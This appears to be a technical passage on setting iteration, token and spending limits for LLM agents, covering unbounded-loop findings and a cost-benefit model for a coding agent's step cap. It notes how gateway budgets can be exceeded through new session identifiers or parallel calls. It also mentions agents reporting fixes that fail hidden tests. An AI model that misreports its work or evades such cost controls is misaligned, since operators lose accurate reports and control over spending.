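LangGraph's limit exists to prevent infinite loops, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. For its call-limit add-on, LangChain also mentions testing and company policies on model use per conversation. Narrative's *Max Iterations Exceeded*, an error page for a commercial agent service, describes the cap as a safeguard against runaway tool loops and a limit on cost.

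None of these reasons requires an error rate, and the guidance from LangChain, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and LiteLLM doesn't derive a limit from a failure target. Developers of general-purpose libraries couldn't have derived their defaults this way, because N_max depends on a particular agent's error rate on particular tasks, which they can't know.

Users often raise the limit when they hit it. UK59 asked in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?* how to get past an error at 25 steps, and another user replied with code that set the limit to 50. LangChain advises developers to check for an unintended cycle first, but notes that complex graphs can reach the default limit without one. Its example raises the limit to 1,000, which allows the two-node agent 500 model calls instead of 13. With ε at 0.1 percent, 39 percent of runs that long would fail, compared with 1.3 percent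 of 13-call runs.

Some software adjusts the limit to the task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a tool that calculates the turn limit from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed. A faster model gets more turns because it can complete more in the same time. But if it also makes more errors, the extra turns increase the risk of failure.

AWS's *AGENTPERF02-BP01 Design efficient reasoning pipelines* recommends a separate cap for each class of task, such as simple lookups or open-ended research. Developers should base the cap on the hardest tasks in the class, so that only runs that have gone badly wrong reach it. Other checks, such as a program that confirms the output is acceptable, should end most runs earlier.

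AWS also recommends reviewing caps regularly, raising a cap if legitimate tasks reach it and lowering it if runs consistently stay well below it. But runs will nearly always stay well below a cap meant only to stop runaway loops, and repeatedly lowering it would eventually cut off difficult tasks that the agent could have completed.

### Loops outside the limit

A limit does nothing if the loop that repeats is outside it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* introduced IAL-SCAN, a program that looks for such loops by reading an agent's code without running it. In July 2026, *When Agents Do Not Stop* reported results for 6,549 public Python projects built with eight frameworks. The analysis works as follows:

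1. Translate each project's code and framework settings into a common list of facts, including its model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits.
2. Connect these facts in a graph. Include links that don't appear as ordinary function calls, such as a framework running a tool after the model requests it.
3. Find cycles that the agent can enter and that repeat model calls, repeat tool calls or make the stored history grow.
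4. Determine what makes each cycle continue and whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
5. Use GPT-5.5 to remove candidates that don't fit the definition, then have people review the rest.

The fourth step left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model reduced them to 74. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of these as unbounded loops, in 47 projects. The six false alarms did have limits, but they were hard to find, for example because a counter outside the loop body enforced them.

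The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of those examined, but this is a minimum. A review of alerts from two simpler methods found seven more loops that IAL-SCAN had missed, and a loop with a limit of a million would pass the test. The results don't show how often these loops ran out of control in use, because the researchers analysed code and not records of live runs.

Retries were the most common problem, accounting for 17 of the 68 loops. In LiteRAG, the program asks a model for a plan and calls it again if the answer is unreadable. A later check can also reject a readable plan and trigger the same call again. Neither loop has a limit on attempts. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool requests or similar calls. When the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. If the replies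 stay empty, the program keeps calling the model with a longer input each time.

Another 14 cases were conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns. A cap on each agent may not help in these cases. For example, suppose an evaluator restarts an agent until its work is good enough, and each run is limited to 25 model calls. Two rejections allow up to 75 calls, and the total is unlimited unless the number of rejections is capped.

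Limits multiply in the same way when agents call other agents. If an agent limited to 10 turns calls a second agent with the same limit once per turn, the two can make 110 model calls. With ε at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one error is 1 percent over 10 calls and 10 percent over 110. The limit on total calls is therefore the one that matters for the failure target. *When Agents Do Not Stop* recommends that frameworks enforce limits wherever a loop can restart the model or another agent, and carry one budget through the whole cycle.

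### Caps on calls, tokens and money

One way to count the total is to put the limit outside the agent. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from agents to model providers. Its *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes limits on calls and spending in a session. In its example, the gateway refuses further calls once a session exceeds 25 calls or $5. Retries and calls by other agents also count if they carry the same session identifier.

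A run can still exceed these limits. The gateway checks spending before a call and adds the cost afterwards, so the last call can go over the budget. The sample error message shows $5.0032 spent out of $5.00. Several calls sent at once could exceed the budget by more, because all of them might pass the check before the gateway records any of their costs. The program calling the gateway also supplies the session identifier, so a retry with a new identifier gets a new budget. The counters expire after an hour by default, which may give a long run more than one budget. An operator with overnight jobs would need to extend that time.

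Runs can also overshoot token limits. Strands Agents, another agent library, checks its token limits only between turns, so one very long response can exceed them. Its total-token limit counts the earlier conversation again in every call, so doubling the limit allows only about 40 percent more calls if each iteration adds the same amount of text.

AWS recommends separate limits on the time and tokens that retries can use. An identical retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt, so AWS advises changing something, such as the wording of the request, the model or the tool. When the retry budget runs out, the agent should return a partial answer that marks what is missing, or report that it can't complete the task.

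### What a low limit costs

When a task needs 40 steps but the limit is 30, the operator pays for 30 steps and may get nothing. If each step adds the same amount of text to the context, those 30 steps use 57 percent of the input tokens of a complete run. Starting again with a limit of 40 brings the total to 157 percent. Resuming the saved session avoids most of this waste, if the harness supports it.

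To find out how many runs a limit would cut off, an operator needs trial runs with a much higher limit. Suppose the coding agent from the test-fixing example attempts 200 similar tasks with a limit of 60 steps, and the operator checks every result with tests hidden from the agent. The table gives hypothetical results, where "Other endings" are runs in which the agent gave up or reported a fix that failed the hidden tests.

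| Steps | Runs in progress at the start | Correct fixes | Other endings | Chance of a correct fix per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 | 70 | 6 | 4.3% |
| 11–20 | 124 | 52 | 6 | 5.5% |
| 21–30 | 66 | 24 | 5 | 4.7% |
| 31–40 | 37 | 11 | 4 | 3.7% |
| 41–50 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 51–60 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0.7% |

The last column shows the number of correct fixes divided by the total steps all runs took in that range. I assume that runs end at an even rate within each range.

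Reducing the limit from 60 steps to 40 would lose 4 of the 161 correct fixes and save 9 percent of the steps. Reducing it to 20 would lose 39 fixes, almost a quarter, and save 31 percent of the steps. Both limits would save a larger share of tokens than of steps, because late steps have the longest inputs.

With a limit of 30 during the trial, the operator would have seen 37 unfinished runs and could not have known that 15 of them would succeed. An operator who sees only the stopped runs therefore can't tell whether the limit is too low. AWS recommends recording why each run ended, which shows how often runs reach the limit. To find out what those runs would have achieved, the operator has to let some of them continue, preferably in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no damage.

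In this example, long runs are less likely to succeed than short ones. A run still in progress after 40 steps has an 18 percent chance of succeeding by step 60, while the success rate for all runs is about 80 percent. This pattern may not hold for other agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that when different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs were slightly longer.

### When another step is worth taking

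The chance of success is only one side of the decision. Let p be the probability that the next step completes the task correctly, V the value of a completed task, h the probability that the step causes harm, D the cost of that harm and c the price of the step. Taking one more step and then stopping has an expected gain of

pV − hD − c

compared with stopping now. The step is worth taking if

pV > hD + c

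or, dividing by V, if p > (hD + c)/V.

Suppose a correct fix is worth $50, a step costs $0.20, and each step has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1.00 per step, so a step is worth taking only if its expected benefit exceeds $1.20. If the step has a 5 percent chance of completing the fix, its expected benefit is $2.50 and the agent should continue. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected benefit is $1.00 and the agent should stop. The break-even chance is 2.4 percent.

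Most of the $1.20 is expected harm, so halving the chance of harm would lower the threshold to 1.4 percent, while free model calls would lower it only to 2 percent. The rule leaves out money already spent on the run because the operator can't recover it by continuing. If the agent could stop now and hand over a partial result worth $20, finishing would add only $30, and the threshold would rise to 4 percent.

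A rule that is based only on the next step can stop an agent too early. Suppose the agent has to read files for five steps before it can attempt a fix on the sixth, which has a 40 percent chance of success. Each of the first five steps has an expected loss of $1.20, so the rule would stop the agent immediately. But the sixth step has an expected gain of $18.80, which makes the expected gain for all six about $12.80.

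To allow for this, the operator can add up the expected gains over several steps. If s_i is the probability that the run is still going at the i-th further step, the expected gain from continuing for up to k steps is

G_k = s₁(p₁V − h₁D − c₁) + … + s_k(p_kV − h_kD − c_k)

The agent should continue if G_k is positive for any k. Checking the next step alone is enough if, from then on, the chance of finishing doesn't rise and neither the chance of harm nor the price of a step falls. In that case, if the next step has no expected gain, no later step has one either, so every term in the sum is zero or negative and G_k can't be positive for any k.

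The trial runs appear to meet this condition after step 40. The chance of a correct fix is above the 2.4 percent threshold in each range up to that point, then drops to 1.6 and 0.7 percent in the next two ranges. But the 1.6 percent estimate comes from only three correct fixes in about 190 steps. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.6 percent, which includes the threshold, so a limit of 50 could also be right.

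These are averages over all the runs that reach a given step. A run that has just reduced its failing tests from three to one probably has a higher chance of finishing than average. A harness could use such signals to stop some runs before the limit. AWS suggests using the agent's confidence as one reason to stop, but an operator would first need to compare that confidence with actual results, since an agent can be confident in a wrong fix.

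### Setting the coding agent's limit

The operator can now combine the stopping rule with a failure target and a spending cap:

1. Define the failure and set a target. Here, a failure is a harmful change costing $1,000, and the operator accepts a 5 percent chance of one in a run that uses every allowed step.
2. Estimate the error rate. The 200 trial runs took about 3,715 steps. If none of them caused harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.08 percent per step, which the operator rounds up to 0.1 percent. Dividing the 5 percent target by this rate gives a limit of 50 steps.
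3. Use the completion lengths to find where continuing stops being worthwhile. In the trial, this is after step 40.
4. Set a spending cap. If the operator will pay at most $9 for a run, that allows 45 steps at $0.20 each.
5. Take the smallest of the three numbers, which is 40, and also keep the $9 cap, because some steps may cost much more than average.
6. Apply both limits to the total for the task, including retries and calls by other agents.
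7. Reserve the last few steps for an orderly ending. At step 37, for example, the harness could tell the agent to stop editing, run the tests and report what remains to be done.

The bound in step 2 assumes the chance of harm is the same at every step. The trial included only 295 steps in the range 31 to 40, so the data can't rule out a higher rate there. If the operator suspects a higher rate, a lower limit or more long trial runs would be sensible.

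The next table compares several limits on the same 200 tasks. Each correct fix adds $50 to the net value, and each step subtracts $0.20 plus $1.00 of expected harm.

| Limit | Correct fixes | Steps taken | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 1,620 | $1,556 |
| 20 | 122 | 2,570 | $3,016 |
| 30 | 146 | 3,085 | $3,598 |
| 40 | 157 | 3,380 | $3,794 |
| 50 | 160 | 3,570 | $3,716 |
| 60 | 161 | 3,715 | $3,592 |

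Net value varies by only about $1 per task for limits between 30 and 60 steps, but a limit of 10 yields about $11 less per task than the best limit. The best limit also depends on the estimated rate of harm, for which the operator used an upper bound. If the true rate were 0.01 percent, the threshold for continuing would be 0.6 percent, and the agent should run for the full 60 steps.

A stricter failure target can make the limit too low to be useful. With a 1 percent target, the same error rate allows only 10 steps, and the agent would complete 70 fixes instead of 157. Instead of accepting that loss, the operator could have the agent work in a copy of the project, with a person approving each change before it reaches the original. If that reduced the chance of harm to 0.025 percent per step, a 40-step limit would meet the 1 percent target.
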